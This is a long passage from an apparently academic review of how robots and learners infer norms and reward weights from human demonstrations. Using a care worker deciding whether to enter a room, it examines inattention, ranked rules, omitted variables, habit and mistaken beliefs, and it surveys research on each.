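Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the trajectory τ, such as its distance from the laptop. The person puts weight θᵢ on that feature and gives it attention βᵢ while demonstrating. If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the value of θᵢ. The person then behaves as they would if θᵢ were near zero, so we can't tell from the behavior whether they weren't attending to the feature or don't care about it.

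The formula contains the weight and the attention level only as a product, so a weight of 20 with an attention level of 0.5 predicts the same trajectories as a weight of 10 with an attention level of 1. No single set of demonstrations, however large, can separate weight from attention. Merker and colleagues get around this by asking the person for new demonstrations that attend to the neglected feature and assigning the two sets different attention levels.

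The multiplier also represents inattention differently from the way the care worker's attention lapses. If we fit it to her record, with separate attention levels for privacy and for the bell, the probability of waiting depends on β_P·w_P − β_B·k. She waits on 70% of visits at both lengths, which requires β_B to be zero and β_P·w_P to be 0.85. The model then fits her record perfectly but implies that she pays no attention to the bell, when in fact she always hears it and sometimes overlooks the door. Merker and colleagues estimate attention differently, by looking for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, but the example shows that an extra parameter for attention helps only if attention fails in the way the model assumes.

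They acknowledge that their version is crude because it treats attention to a feature as all or nothing and as constant through a session, whereas people's attention may wander within a single movement. In one of their simulated cases, neglect did little harm. The simulated person ignored the cup's height above the table but attended to the other three features, and the trajectories could still happen to keep a good height. A person can therefore appear to follow a rule they are neglecting if the other rules favor the same behavior.

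### Rules that nothing outweighs

Consider a worker with the opposite ranking to the one above, who will never enter uninvited, however long the bell rings. The learner has seen her wait for up to 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a 20-step wait is S(0.99, 20) = 18.2, so the learner can infer only that w_P exceeds about 18.2. The penalty for a 50-step wait is 39.5. If the learner settles on a weight between 18.2 and 39.5, it will reproduce everything she has done, but it will enter uninvited when the alternative is a 50-step wait, which she would never do.

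For a Boltzmann learner, each increase in the weight makes her record slightly more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate grows without limit, and whatever the programmer added to stop it determines the answer. Suppose the learner has an exponential prior with a mean of 20 and sees 50 visits, all with waits of 20 steps. The most probable weight is then 25.1, and a robot with that weight goes in when the wait is 50 steps. Raising the estimate to 39.5 would take about 88 million more such visits. A single visit on which she sat out a 50-step wait would raise it to 42.4, but the robot would then go in when the wait is 80 steps, which counts as a loss of 55.2. The learner therefore treats a person who refuses on principle to go in as someone who would go in if the wait were slightly longer than the longest she has sat out so far.

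For this door, a large enough weight would solve the problem, because even endless ringing adds up to a penalty of at most 100. Kasenberg and Scheutz in effect gave their cleaning robot such a weight. A single injury carries a penalty of 40,000, while violating the three other norms (weights 200, 5 and 1) at every step forever adds up to 100 × 206 = 20,600. When outcomes are certain, the robot therefore treats avoiding injury as strictly more important than the other norms. To infer such a gap, a learner would have to see conflicts extreme enough to reveal it.

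The planners this method descends from often ranked rules strictly. The algorithm in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) finds a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. Reyes Castro and colleagues sort rules into ranked groups, add up the weighted durations of violations within each group, and compare two trajectories group by group, starting with the highest-ranked, so weights matter only between rules of the same rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a similar scheme in their theory but use only weights in their implementation. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each rule a reward and maximize the sum, so several minor rules together can outweigh a major one. A learner has to find out which of these schemes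 the demonstrator uses, rather than choose one as an engineer building a planner can.

People may not have a complete ranking either. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a format for self-driving cars' rules in which some pairs can be left unranked. In their example, a car can either pass an obstacle too closely or cross the lane boundary, and a rulebook that does not rank clearance against lane keeping permits both. If every pair is ranked, the rulebook reduces to the strict ranking of minimum-violation planning. A driver who has not ranked these two rules might squeeze past one day and cross the line the next, and a Boltzmann learner would infer that she gives them about equal weight.

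Some evidence suggests that people do rank rules. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) checked a hierarchy of driving rules against a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories and report that the two align well. They score a trajectory by adding up the weights of the rules it breaks, where a rule with m rules ranked below it has a weight of 2^m. Like the weights of 256, 16 and 1 above, these can imitate a complete ranking, but only if each rule counts as simply broken or kept. If violations count by duration, breaking the lowest rule for three time steps outweighs breaking the rule ranked just above it for one.

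#### Inferring the ranking itself

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for inferring several reward functions from pairwise choices, along with their order of importance and a threshold for each. A lower-ranked reward affects the choice only when the options differ too little in every higher-ranked reward for those differences to matter.

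No single reward function can represent a strict ranking of two continuous quantities, and thresholds add a further difficulty. Suppose a worker ignores a one-step difference in violations of an important rule but not a two-step difference. Option A violates the important rule for 2 steps and a minor rule for 0, option B violates them for 1 and 3 steps, and option C for 0 and 6. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the important rule differs by only one step and the minor rule decides. But she prefers C to A, because they differ by two steps on the important rule. No weights can reproduce this cycle of preferences, because weighted sums always put the options in order.

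Hüyük and colleagues tested the learner on simulated cancer treatment, where the doctors' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold and their second was to shrink the tumor. The ranked model predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a model with a single reward. A researcher who looked only at predictions could easily accept the single reward. The difference was larger when Hüyük and colleagues used the inferred rewards to plan treatment. The simulated experts preferred the ranked model's plans to the single-reward model's about 69% of the time, though this varied a lot between runs.

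They also applied both models to liver transplants in the United States, using records of 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 donated organs. The models explained who received each liver by the patient's need (how soon they would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the transplant would add). The single reward was

r = 0.0086 · benefit + 0.0137 · need

so that about 1.6 days of extra benefit always made up for one day of need. The ranked model put need first, with a threshold equivalent to about 64 days. In that model, benefit can decide between two patients whose need is similar, but no benefit can outweigh a gap in need of more than 65 days. For a gap of 100 days, the single reward would give the liver to the less urgent patient if it added 160 days more for them, whereas the ranked model would give it to the more urgent patient regardless.

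The ranked model better matches the actual procedure, which offers livers to the sickest patients first and then lets clinicians decline an organ in the hope of a more beneficial one. This match is persuasive, although the ranking may come from the order of the procedure's steps and not from anyone's values. Planning with an inferred ranking is also feasible, since *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms that provably converge to policies that are optimal for ranked objectives.

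### What a violation shows about the norm

Inverse norm conflict resolution assumes the list of norms is known. Other models infer whether a norm exists at all, which requires a way to interpret the behavior of people who break it.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people infer norms from behavior. They showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and an onlooker may or may not ask the diner to return it. In the other, someone drops paper in the street. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted. Their belief in the norm fell when they saw the violation and rose again if the onlooker objected.

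Bayes' rule reproduces this pattern. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that there is a norm against leaving trays behind. People leave their trays 30% of the time if there is a norm and 80% of the time if there is not, so after one abandoned tray the probability of a norm drops to 27%. If onlookers object half the time when there is a norm and 5% of the time when there is none, an objection raises the probability to 79%. The objection does not explain why Bailey left the tray, but it shows that the violation was poor evidence about whether the norm existed.

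Tan and Ong compared several models in which norms, desires or both cause actions. The models with both correlated with participants' judgments at between 0.83 and 0.98. The correlations for a model with only norms were 0.38 for the trays and 0.46 for the litter, while those for a model with only desires were 0.94 and 0.77. People evidently explain a violation largely by what the violator wanted. A learner that can adjust only the weights of norms cannot explain a violation this way unless someone has added the desire to its list. None of these models includes inattention. Participants read that Bailey decided to leave the tray, so they had no reason to wonder whether Bailey had noticed the tray-return station.

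Current language models make less use of other people's violations. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated cafés, shops and similar places as newcomers who had 200 steps to work out a hidden, arbitrary rule. Whenever anyone broke the rule, a red cross marked them for one step. In the tests that followed, the best model completed its task without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being marked, but they learned little from seeing others comply or get marked. The crosses make this problem easier than the one in the care home, where there may be nobody in the corridor to object when a worker overlooks a closed door.

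In Oldenburg and Tan's (2024) *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated agents learn norms from behavior alone, without sanctions. The agents gather apples beside a river that needs regular cleaning. A newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps and updates its belief in each of 68 possible norms, five of which the others follow. It assumes that everyone else plans to comply and knows the norms for certain. Oldenburg and Tan concede that this assumption may be inaccurate, since the others may also be unsure of the norms, but it means the newcomer does not have to infer what everyone else believes.

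The newcomer quickly learned most of the five norms, but not the one that obliged farmers to pay the agents who clean the river. A farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan explain that the newcomer often mistook a norm that was hard to satisfy for one that did not exist. This is the same error as giving the inattentive care worker a low weight on privacy, because the learner could not represent a person who accepts a rule but fails to follow it.

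The newcomer also believed in many norms that nobody held. When there were five real norms, it found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For instance, it concluded that moving was forbidden when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because regular cleaning meant that it never saw anyone move in such conditions. Language models overlearn in a related way. In *Reading the Room* (2026), models new to a simulated community had to pick up an enforced norm, such as using a smiley face, while ignoring individual members' habits, such as writing in lower case. Even when they described the norm correctly, they failed to separate it from the habits.

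When each generation learns norms from the last, a norm can disappear because learners misread lapses. Oldenburg and Tan simulated agents that died and were replaced by novices. Every ten steps, each agent chose again which of its probable norms to follow, so it could abandon an obligation halfway through, for example on its way to clean the river. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the population forgot all of its original obligations. They suggest that the interruptions partly caused this, because each abandoned attempt left novices with less evidence that the obligation existed.

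## Rules and motives the learner has left out

The care worker outside the closed door may also be following a rule that is missing from the learner's list. Suppose the resident's roommate is asleep and the worker has a rule against waking people. Waking the roommate is as bad to her as four steps of ringing, and her weight on privacy, w_P, is 2. Going in carries a penalty of 2 + 4 = 6, so she waits when she expects six steps of ringing (a penalty of 5.85 at γ = 0.99) and enters when she expects seven (6.79). The learner's list has only the privacy rule and the bell rule, so it infers a w_P of about 6, three times the true weight.

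This wrong weight predicts all of the worker's choices while the roommate is in bed. When the roommate is away, the expected wait is four steps, which carries a penalty of 3.94. The worker's penalty for going in now is only 2, so she enters. A robot with a privacy weight of 6 would stay outside and let the bell ring.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When an outcome depends on two quantities and a linear regression includes only one of them, the coefficient of the included quantity absorbs part of the effect of the other:

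estimated coefficient = true coefficient + (coefficient of the omitted quantity) × (slope of the omitted quantity on the included one)

In the example this gives 2 + 4 × 1 = 6, because each intrusion wakes the roommate once. If the roommate were there on a random 30% of visits, the slope would be 0.3 and a linear regression would give 3.2. A learner that fits choices would also get a value between 2 and 6, depending on which waits were in its data.

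### How an omission can reverse a ranking

An unlisted rule can also favor entering. Suppose a resident has fallen, and the worker has a duty to check on anyone who falls, with a weight of 6 for each step of delay. Her weight on privacy, w_P, is 5. Waiting one step would cost her 1 for the bell and 6 for the delay, while entering costs 5, so she enters at once. The learner observes that she doesn't ring for even one step and infers that w_P is below 1, which would make an intrusion less bad than a step of ringing. To her, it is five times as bad. At the next door, where nobody has fallen, she would wait up to five steps, but a robot with the inferred weight would enter immediately.

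One formula covers both cases. Let u be the weight of the unlisted rule. Entering violates it for a steps more than waiting does, and each step of waiting violates it for b steps. The worker then enters if w_P + ua is less than (1 + ub) · S(γ, k), and the learner infers

w_P′ = (w_P + ua) / (1 + ub)

For the roommate, a is 1 and b is 0, which gives (2 + 4)/1 = 6. For the fallen resident, a is 0 and b is 1, which gives 5/7, or about 0.71. Since waits come in whole steps, the learner can infer only that the weight is below 1.

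The error disappears if violations of the unlisted rule do not vary with violations of the listed ones. For example, if the bell has already woken the roommate, going in makes no difference to her, so a and b are both zero and the learner infers the correct weight of 2. The error can also disappear by chance if the unlisted rule raises the penalties for entering and for waiting by the same proportion.

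The error does no harm, and can even help, as long as the correlation behind it lasts. A robot that had the worker's true privacy weight of 2 but no rule about the roommate would go in whenever it expected three or more steps of ringing, and wake the roommate every time. The inflated weight of 6 makes up for the missing rule, so correcting the weight without adding the rule would make the robot behave worse at this door.

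The correlation can break when circumstances change, as when the roommate goes away, but a robot's own planning can also break it. Suppose the robot can stop the bell by talking to the resident through a loudspeaker. This breaks neither of the listed rules, so the robot counts no penalty for it and uses the loudspeaker for every bell, waking the roommate each time. The worker would use the loudspeaker only if she expected at least five steps of ringing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern in rewards learned from people's comparisons. When the comparisons depend on features the learner cannot observe, the learned reward may predict new comparisons well and still lead to poor behavior, because an agent that optimizes it ends up in situations unlike those in the data.

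### Effort, self-interest and habit

People also act on motives that are not rules, and a learner that can adjust only the weights of norms will mistake these motives for priorities. Suppose the worker's desk is at the far end of the corridor, and the walk is as bad to her as two steps of ringing. If her true privacy weight is 3, she behaves like someone with a weight of 5. Self-interest may also lower the estimate. If the home logs how long each bell rings and she worries about her appraisal, a step of ringing might be as bad to her as 2 instead of 1, and a true weight of 6 would look like a weight of 3.

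A robot should probably avoid waking the roommate, so an inflated weight that has this effect has some merit. But the robot has no reason to act as if it shared the worker's tiredness or her fear of a bad appraisal. In the appraisal case, doing so would give residents half the privacy she thinks they deserve.

Habit is harder to fit into the formula because it has no fixed weight. Suppose a worker learned years ago to go in if the wait will be longer than five steps, and still does so without thinking. She leaves the same record as a colleague who weighs an intrusion at 5.4. If the home now reserved the bell for emergencies, the colleague would start going in sooner, but the first worker might keep following her five-step rule.

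*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) proposes a learner that has no weights and makes no allowance for such motives. If the demonstrations show only one action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory there. If they show several, it treats each as permitted, and it treats actions they never show as forbidden. Scheutz and Little point out that an action the learner treats as obligatory may simply be the best one in that state, and that one it treats as forbidden may only be suboptimal.

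This caveat applies to most of what the learner found in the experiment, which used a simulated supermarket with 437 positions where a shopper has to fetch a basket. The demonstrator was an agent trained by reinforcement learning. It lost 1 point for each step and 50 for each norm violation, and gained 1,000 for reaching the baskets. From 1,000 of its trips, the learner inferred that a particular action was obligatory in 278 of the 349 reachable non-goal positions. The simulation monitors twelve norms, such as not shoplifting, not bumping into shelves and not crowding other shoppers. None of them requires a shopper in an empty aisle to walk north instead of east. Most of the 278 obligations therefore probably come from the penalty for each step, which is an effort motive. Where two routes were equally short, the obligation may come from the agent having settled on one of them, which is much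 like a habit.

The learner showed the same confusion when it derived more general obligations from two complete shopping trips. It inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm in the simulation, but fetching a basket is only a convenient first step that the demonstrator's plan always included. The learner could not distinguish the two from these trips, even though the shopping lists differed.

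Scheutz and Little also ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the basket task. It took about 50 hours, but it recovered roughly the demonstrator's actual reward, including the cost of 1 point per step. They object, fairly, that such a reward function contains no normative principles. But the algorithm did attribute the demonstrator's efficiency to the cost of walking, which the norm learner could not represent.

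Mistaking the efficient route for a duty was mostly harmless for the study's purpose. An agent restricted to actions inferred to be obligatory or permitted fetched the basket almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms, while an unrestricted agent needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. The mistake is a cautious one as long as the shop stays the same, but if a spill blocked the aisle, every detour that no demonstrator had taken would count as forbidden.

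### A duty that depends on a missing fact

A learner can also go wrong because it lacks a fact on which a rule depends. In the consent experiment of Kasenberg and colleagues, that fact was whether the person's last signal gave consent. The state recorded only whether the robot had given care at the previous step and whether the person was currently giving consent, withdrawing it, or doing neither, so there were six possible states. The reward learner assigned a reward to each state, and in every trial the resulting policy chose wrongly in 30% to 70% of steps.

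The results were this bad because no rewards on the six states could make the best action depend on the signals. The robot's action determines only whether the next state records care or no care, and the signals arrive at random, with the same probabilities whatever the robot does. The best action is therefore the same in all six states: either always give care or never give it. Such a robot is wrong about half the time, more or less often depending on how long consent lasted in that trial, which fits the reported range. The learner had turned a duty that depends on consent into a general preference for or against giving care.

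Kasenberg and colleagues blame the failure on the robot's missing memory of the last signal. However, the state in this setup contains a trace of that signal. If the robot has obeyed the norm so far, it gave care at the previous step exactly when consent was in force, unless a new signal has just arrived. A policy of repeating the last action until a new signal comes would therefore follow the norm. A learner could have found this policy by assigning rewards to state-action pairs instead of states alone, so the test is weaker evidence against reward learning than its error rates suggest. But a robot using this policy that makes one mistake would repeat it until the next signal, and many rules leave no such trace in the state.

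Storing the robot's entire history in the state would preserve the missing fact, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that the robot would then never be in the same state twice and could not learn from experience. They also concede that their own method depends on someone supplying the right propositions. A norm learner can work out that it needs to remember the last signal of consent only if it can observe consentGiven. If nobody has included that proposition, the learner will make a similar mistake.

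### Testing whether any listed objective explains the behavior

Most learners calculate which of the listed objectives fits best, without checking whether any of them fits well. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also lowers the arm, so the robot wrongly infers that she wants it closer to the table. The usual update rule changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature, regardless of why the person pushed.

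Bobu and colleagues estimate whether a push was about a listed feature from how efficient it was. They compute the gentlest push u\* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount and compare it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a person pushes mostly sideways with a squared force of 10, and the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm just as much is straight down, with a squared force of 1. Then β̂ is 7/18, or about 0.39. If the gentlest push had a squared force of 9.5 instead, β̂ would be 7. A low value suggests that the person wasn't trying to lower the arm. The robot uses example pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something on its list. It changes its weights less when this probability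 is low.

They tested this with 12 people, who each corrected the way the arm carried a cup. In two of the four tasks, the feature that needed correcting was missing from the robot's list. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β̂ ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. The participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot better understood how they wanted the task done (p = 0.46). This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing and does not add the missing feature.

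*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, extended the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot uses the usual Boltzmann model, with a single constant β for all the listed features. Many learners fix β in advance, but this one starts with 19 possible sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and updates the probability of every combination. All the sets of weights have the same overall length, because larger weights could otherwise offset a smaller β. If even the best weights fit only with a low β, the demonstrations are almost random under the model, which suggests that the person cares about something outside the listed features.

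Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list contained efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list, β was correctly low for all weights.

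The method failed when the same people started from a different position. They still kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Others took a direct route past the laptop, and β stayed low for those paths. Given all 12 demonstrations together, the robot somewhat favored the laptop as the explanation over the alternatives, but with low confidence.

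This is omitted-variable bias in a real experiment, and the care worker's case shows why a measure of fit can miss it. If the roommate is always in bed, a privacy weight of 6 fits the worker's record perfectly, so β is high. If the roommate is instead away on a random half of the visits, then for waits of three to six steps the worker enters when the roommate is away and waits when she is there. The worker therefore enters half the time at each of these lengths, and no privacy weight can reproduce this unless β is close to zero. The test detects an unlisted rule when it varies independently of the listed ones, but if they always go together, the learner is confident in a wrong answer.

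Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its list of features is long enough to explain almost anything. They recommend collecting more varied demonstrations. They add that one cannot tell from a low β whether the list is incomplete or the person does not choose as the Boltzmann model assumes. The worker who overlooks the privacy rule on some visits would also produce a low β, even though the rule is on the list.

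### Estimating how much is missing

More recent work tries to measure what is missing or to supply it. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study medical records that omit something the doctors could see. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard learner infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

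One method first fits a single reward function to all recorded decisions. It then lets the reward for each patient deviate from the shared one, with a penalty on the size of the deviation, until the decisions look nearly optimal. The average size of the deviations indicates how much relevant information the records may lack. In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether an agent turned left or right at a certain point. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted 67.9% of the actions there, while the method that allows deviations reproduced 99.6%, with an average deviation of 1.2. When two hidden variables determined two separate turns, the average deviation rose to 2.7.

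Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real decisions about treating low blood pressure in intensive care. With all the recorded features, the shared reward matched 63% of the doctors' decisions, and adding the deviations raised this to 89%. The deviations had an average size of 5.6, compared with 13.7 when the learner knew only how much time had passed. Deviations chosen separately for each patient would improve the fit even if no information were missing, so the extra accuracy is not evidence that any is. The method also assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal, so it would count a careless decision as a sign of missing information. And because the method fits the shared reward first, that reward absorbs any unlisted rule that always accompanies a listed one. For the worker whose roommate is always in bed, the estimated omission would be about zero.

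Someone has to change the situation to separate rules that always go together. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that people correct a robot by moving an object while keeping the robot's motion the same, so that only the object can explain the difference. The same approach would work at the door. If the roommate moves out and nothing else changes, the longest wait the worker accepts drops from six steps to two, which reflects the weight of about 4 she gives to not waking the roommate.

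Simply giving the learner a longer list can introduce other errors. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that demonstrations can produce spurious weights on features that do not matter to the person, such as how close a robot arm passes to an apple. Their robot uses a language model to identify features that are probably irrelevant and shrinks their weights toward zero. It also discards what it inferred about features that the person seems to have neglected, then asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories that differ in those features. In simulations, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13% over a standard method after five questions. The robot can ask only about features on its list, so it would never ask the care worker about the roommate unless someone had included her.

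## Demonstrators who act on different beliefs

A worker can know every rule on the learner's list, keep all of them in mind and follow no others, and still mislead the learner because she is wrong about what will happen. Suppose some residents try to get out of bed alone if nobody comes in, and may injure themselves. The worker can go in uninvited, which breaks the privacy rule for certain, or stay outside and leave the resident at risk. Her weight on privacy, w_P, is 5, her weight on injury, w_I, is 200, and she believes the chance of an injury is q. Leaving out discounting, she goes in if

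w_P < q · w_I

With these weights, she goes in whenever she believes the risk is above 0.025.

Now suppose she thinks injuries are ten times rarer than they are. She then goes in only when the true risk p is above 0.25. The learner knows the true risks, assumes that she knows them too, and has already inferred her privacy weight from other doors. It therefore infers an injury weight of 5/0.25 = 20. In general,

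inferred w_I = true w_I × q/p

If a demonstrator believes the risk of injury is 0.02 when it is actually 0.2, the inferred weight on injuries is a tenth of her true weight. Overestimating the risk tenfold would make her seem to care about injuries ten times as much as she does.

The weight of 20 reproduces all her choices at these doors, including those she would regret. When the true risk is 0.2, a robot with this weight expects a penalty of 4 for staying outside, so it stays outside. If the worker knew the risk, she would expect a penalty of 40 and go in. The robot also makes mistakes that the worker would not. She would knock over a monitor, whose damage has a weight of 50, if that were the only way to catch a resident slipping off a chair. The robot would let him fall, because 50 is more than 20.

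### Separating belief from weight

More visits to the same doors cannot correct the error because, as with the broken glass, only the product of risk and weight affects the choice. If she misjudges some risks more than others, the learner may notice that something is wrong. For example, if she underestimates the risk of falls tenfold but judges burns correctly, the learner will infer an injury weight of 20 from her choices about falls and 200 from her choices about burns. But the learner could also conclude that she minds burns more than falls.

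*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, shows how general the problem is by counting unknowns. In an environment with ten states and two actions, ten numbers fully describe someone's policy, one probability for each state, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the discount factor, the rewards and the believed transition probabilities. Economists often reduce this number by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and inverse norm conflict resolution also makes it.

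The learner can find the weight only from a choice in which the worker's belief is known or makes no difference. The case of the slipping resident is one, because he will certainly fall if the worker does nothing. If she knocks over the monitor, her weight on injury must be above 50, whatever she believes about residents getting out of bed.

An observer who knows a demonstrator's weights can use the same reasoning to infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. With these values fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers can infer from the directions of players' serves how likely the players think each serve is to succeed.

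The learner could also observe how the worker behaves when only her beliefs change. Suppose a manager tells her the true risks, and she accepts them. If she starts going in whenever the risk is above 0.025, she had been mistaken about the risk. If she still goes in only above 0.25, she had known the risks all along and her weight is 20. A learner could fit her behavior before and after she is told with one weight and two sets of beliefs. Merker and colleagues similarly fit a single reward function to demonstrations from before and after they direct the person's attention.

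Observing her in a second environment is less reliable. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that a learner can identify rewards up to a constant if it observes the agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. For a person with false beliefs, the learner would need to know what she expects in each environment. If she underestimates every risk tenfold, the learner will infer a weight of 20 in the second ward too.

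A learner can make some correct predictions even with the wrong weight. If the worker came to care twice as much about privacy, she would go in only when the true risk was above 0.5, and a learner with an injury weight of 20 would predict this. The survey cites several similar results where researchers can predict behavior under new conditions without fully identifying the rewards. The prediction about the worker holds only while she keeps misjudging the risk by the same factor.

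### Beliefs about how the world responds

People can also be wrong about how long things take or what their own actions do. Suppose a worker gives privacy a weight of 5.4 but thinks residents come to the door in half the time they take. She waits when a resident will take ten steps, because she expects five, and enters when a resident will take twelve, because she expects six. A learner that uses the true waiting times infers a privacy weight between 9.56 and 11.36, about twice her actual weight.

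Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring such beliefs. They assume that a person acts almost optimally according to an internal model of how the world works, which may be false. The method has two stages:

1. The person performs tasks whose rewards the learner knows. The learner finds the internal model that makes the person's actions most probable, assuming Boltzmann-rational choices.
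2. The person performs a task whose reward the learner does not know. The learner infers the reward using the internal model from the first stage instead of the true dynamics.

The first stage needs more than one task. With a single known target, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight there. With several targets, the learner has to explain all the person's attempts with the same internal model.

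Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid where any cell could be the target. The users had mixed up the controls, so that one might press "left" when only "down" would move them left. The method could infer what the users believed, and it did better with more tasks and when the mix-up was the same everywhere in the grid. In another simulation, a user believed that the arrow keys set an object's velocity when they really set its acceleration, and the method recovered this belief.

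They then tested whether the second stage could recover rewards from users with mixed-up controls. A standard learner that assumed users knew the true controls failed, but the same learner succeeded when it used the internal model from the first stage. A learner that estimated the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect if behavior reveals only a combination of the two.

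The study also included 12 people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each attempted nine landing sites five times to provide data for the first stage. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and the model inferred from their play was of a slower game than the real one. The computer then worked out where each of their commands would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the command that came closest to that result in the real game. With this help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

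This shows that the inferred model was useful, but not that the players believed it. A player who understood gravity perfectly but reacted slowly would also look more competent in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too demanding. They did not try to infer what the human players wanted, since the goal was always to land between the flags. The evidence that the method can recover preferences from people with mistaken beliefs therefore comes entirely from simulations.

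Later work has shown that a demonstrator's bias need not impair inference if the learner knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew each person's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases made inference easier.

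The example of the residents at risk shows how a demonstrator's bias can help the learner. Suppose the true risks on a ward never exceed 0.2, and a worker has weights of 5 on privacy and 20 on injury. If she judges risks correctly, she never goes in, and the learner can infer only that her injury weight is below 25. If she exaggerates every risk fivefold, she goes in whenever the true risk is above 0.05. A learner that knows about the exaggeration can then correctly calculate her injury weight as 5/(5 × 0.05) = 20.

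The learner will rarely know the bias so precisely. Skalse and Abate proved under what conditions a difference between the assumed and actual behavior corrupts the inferred reward. Under certain assumptions, Hong and colleagues bounded how much false beliefs about dynamics can distort that reward.

### Beliefs about the present situation

A worker may also be wrong about the current situation. Suppose she walks into a room without knocking because she thinks the resident is at lunch, but he is in bed. A learner that knows where he is will infer that she gives privacy little weight, even though she did not think she was intruding.

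In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish two ways of counting such violations. An agent violates a norm if the norm exists, its condition is true, and the agent either fails to do what an obligation requires or does what a prohibition forbids. The objective violation count of a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates given the actual facts. The subjective violation count is the highest such total across all situations compatible with the agent's beliefs.

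In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches an autonomous car from behind. One norm requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles (weight 1), and another forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car does not know whether there is a cyclist.

| Violation count | Car moves right | Car does not move right |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, no cyclist | 0 | 1 |
| Objective, cyclist | 2 | 1 |
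| Subjective | 2 | 1 |

The car minimizes its subjective count by not moving right, even if no cyclist is there. Suppose a learner can see that the road is clear and tries to infer the weights. If the learner uses the objective count, the car seems to have broken the norm about emergency vehicles without avoiding any other violation, which makes sense only if that norm has a weight of zero. If the learner uses the subjective count, it correctly infers that the norm about cyclists weighs at least as much as the norm about emergency vehicles.

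A learner should therefore use the subjective count to interpret behavior, because people choose according to what they believe. The objective count is the right one for measuring how often staff actually intrude on residents. Both counts use the same weights, so a robot can combine the weights the learner recovers with its own information about who is in the room, and it need not copy the worker's mistake about lunch.

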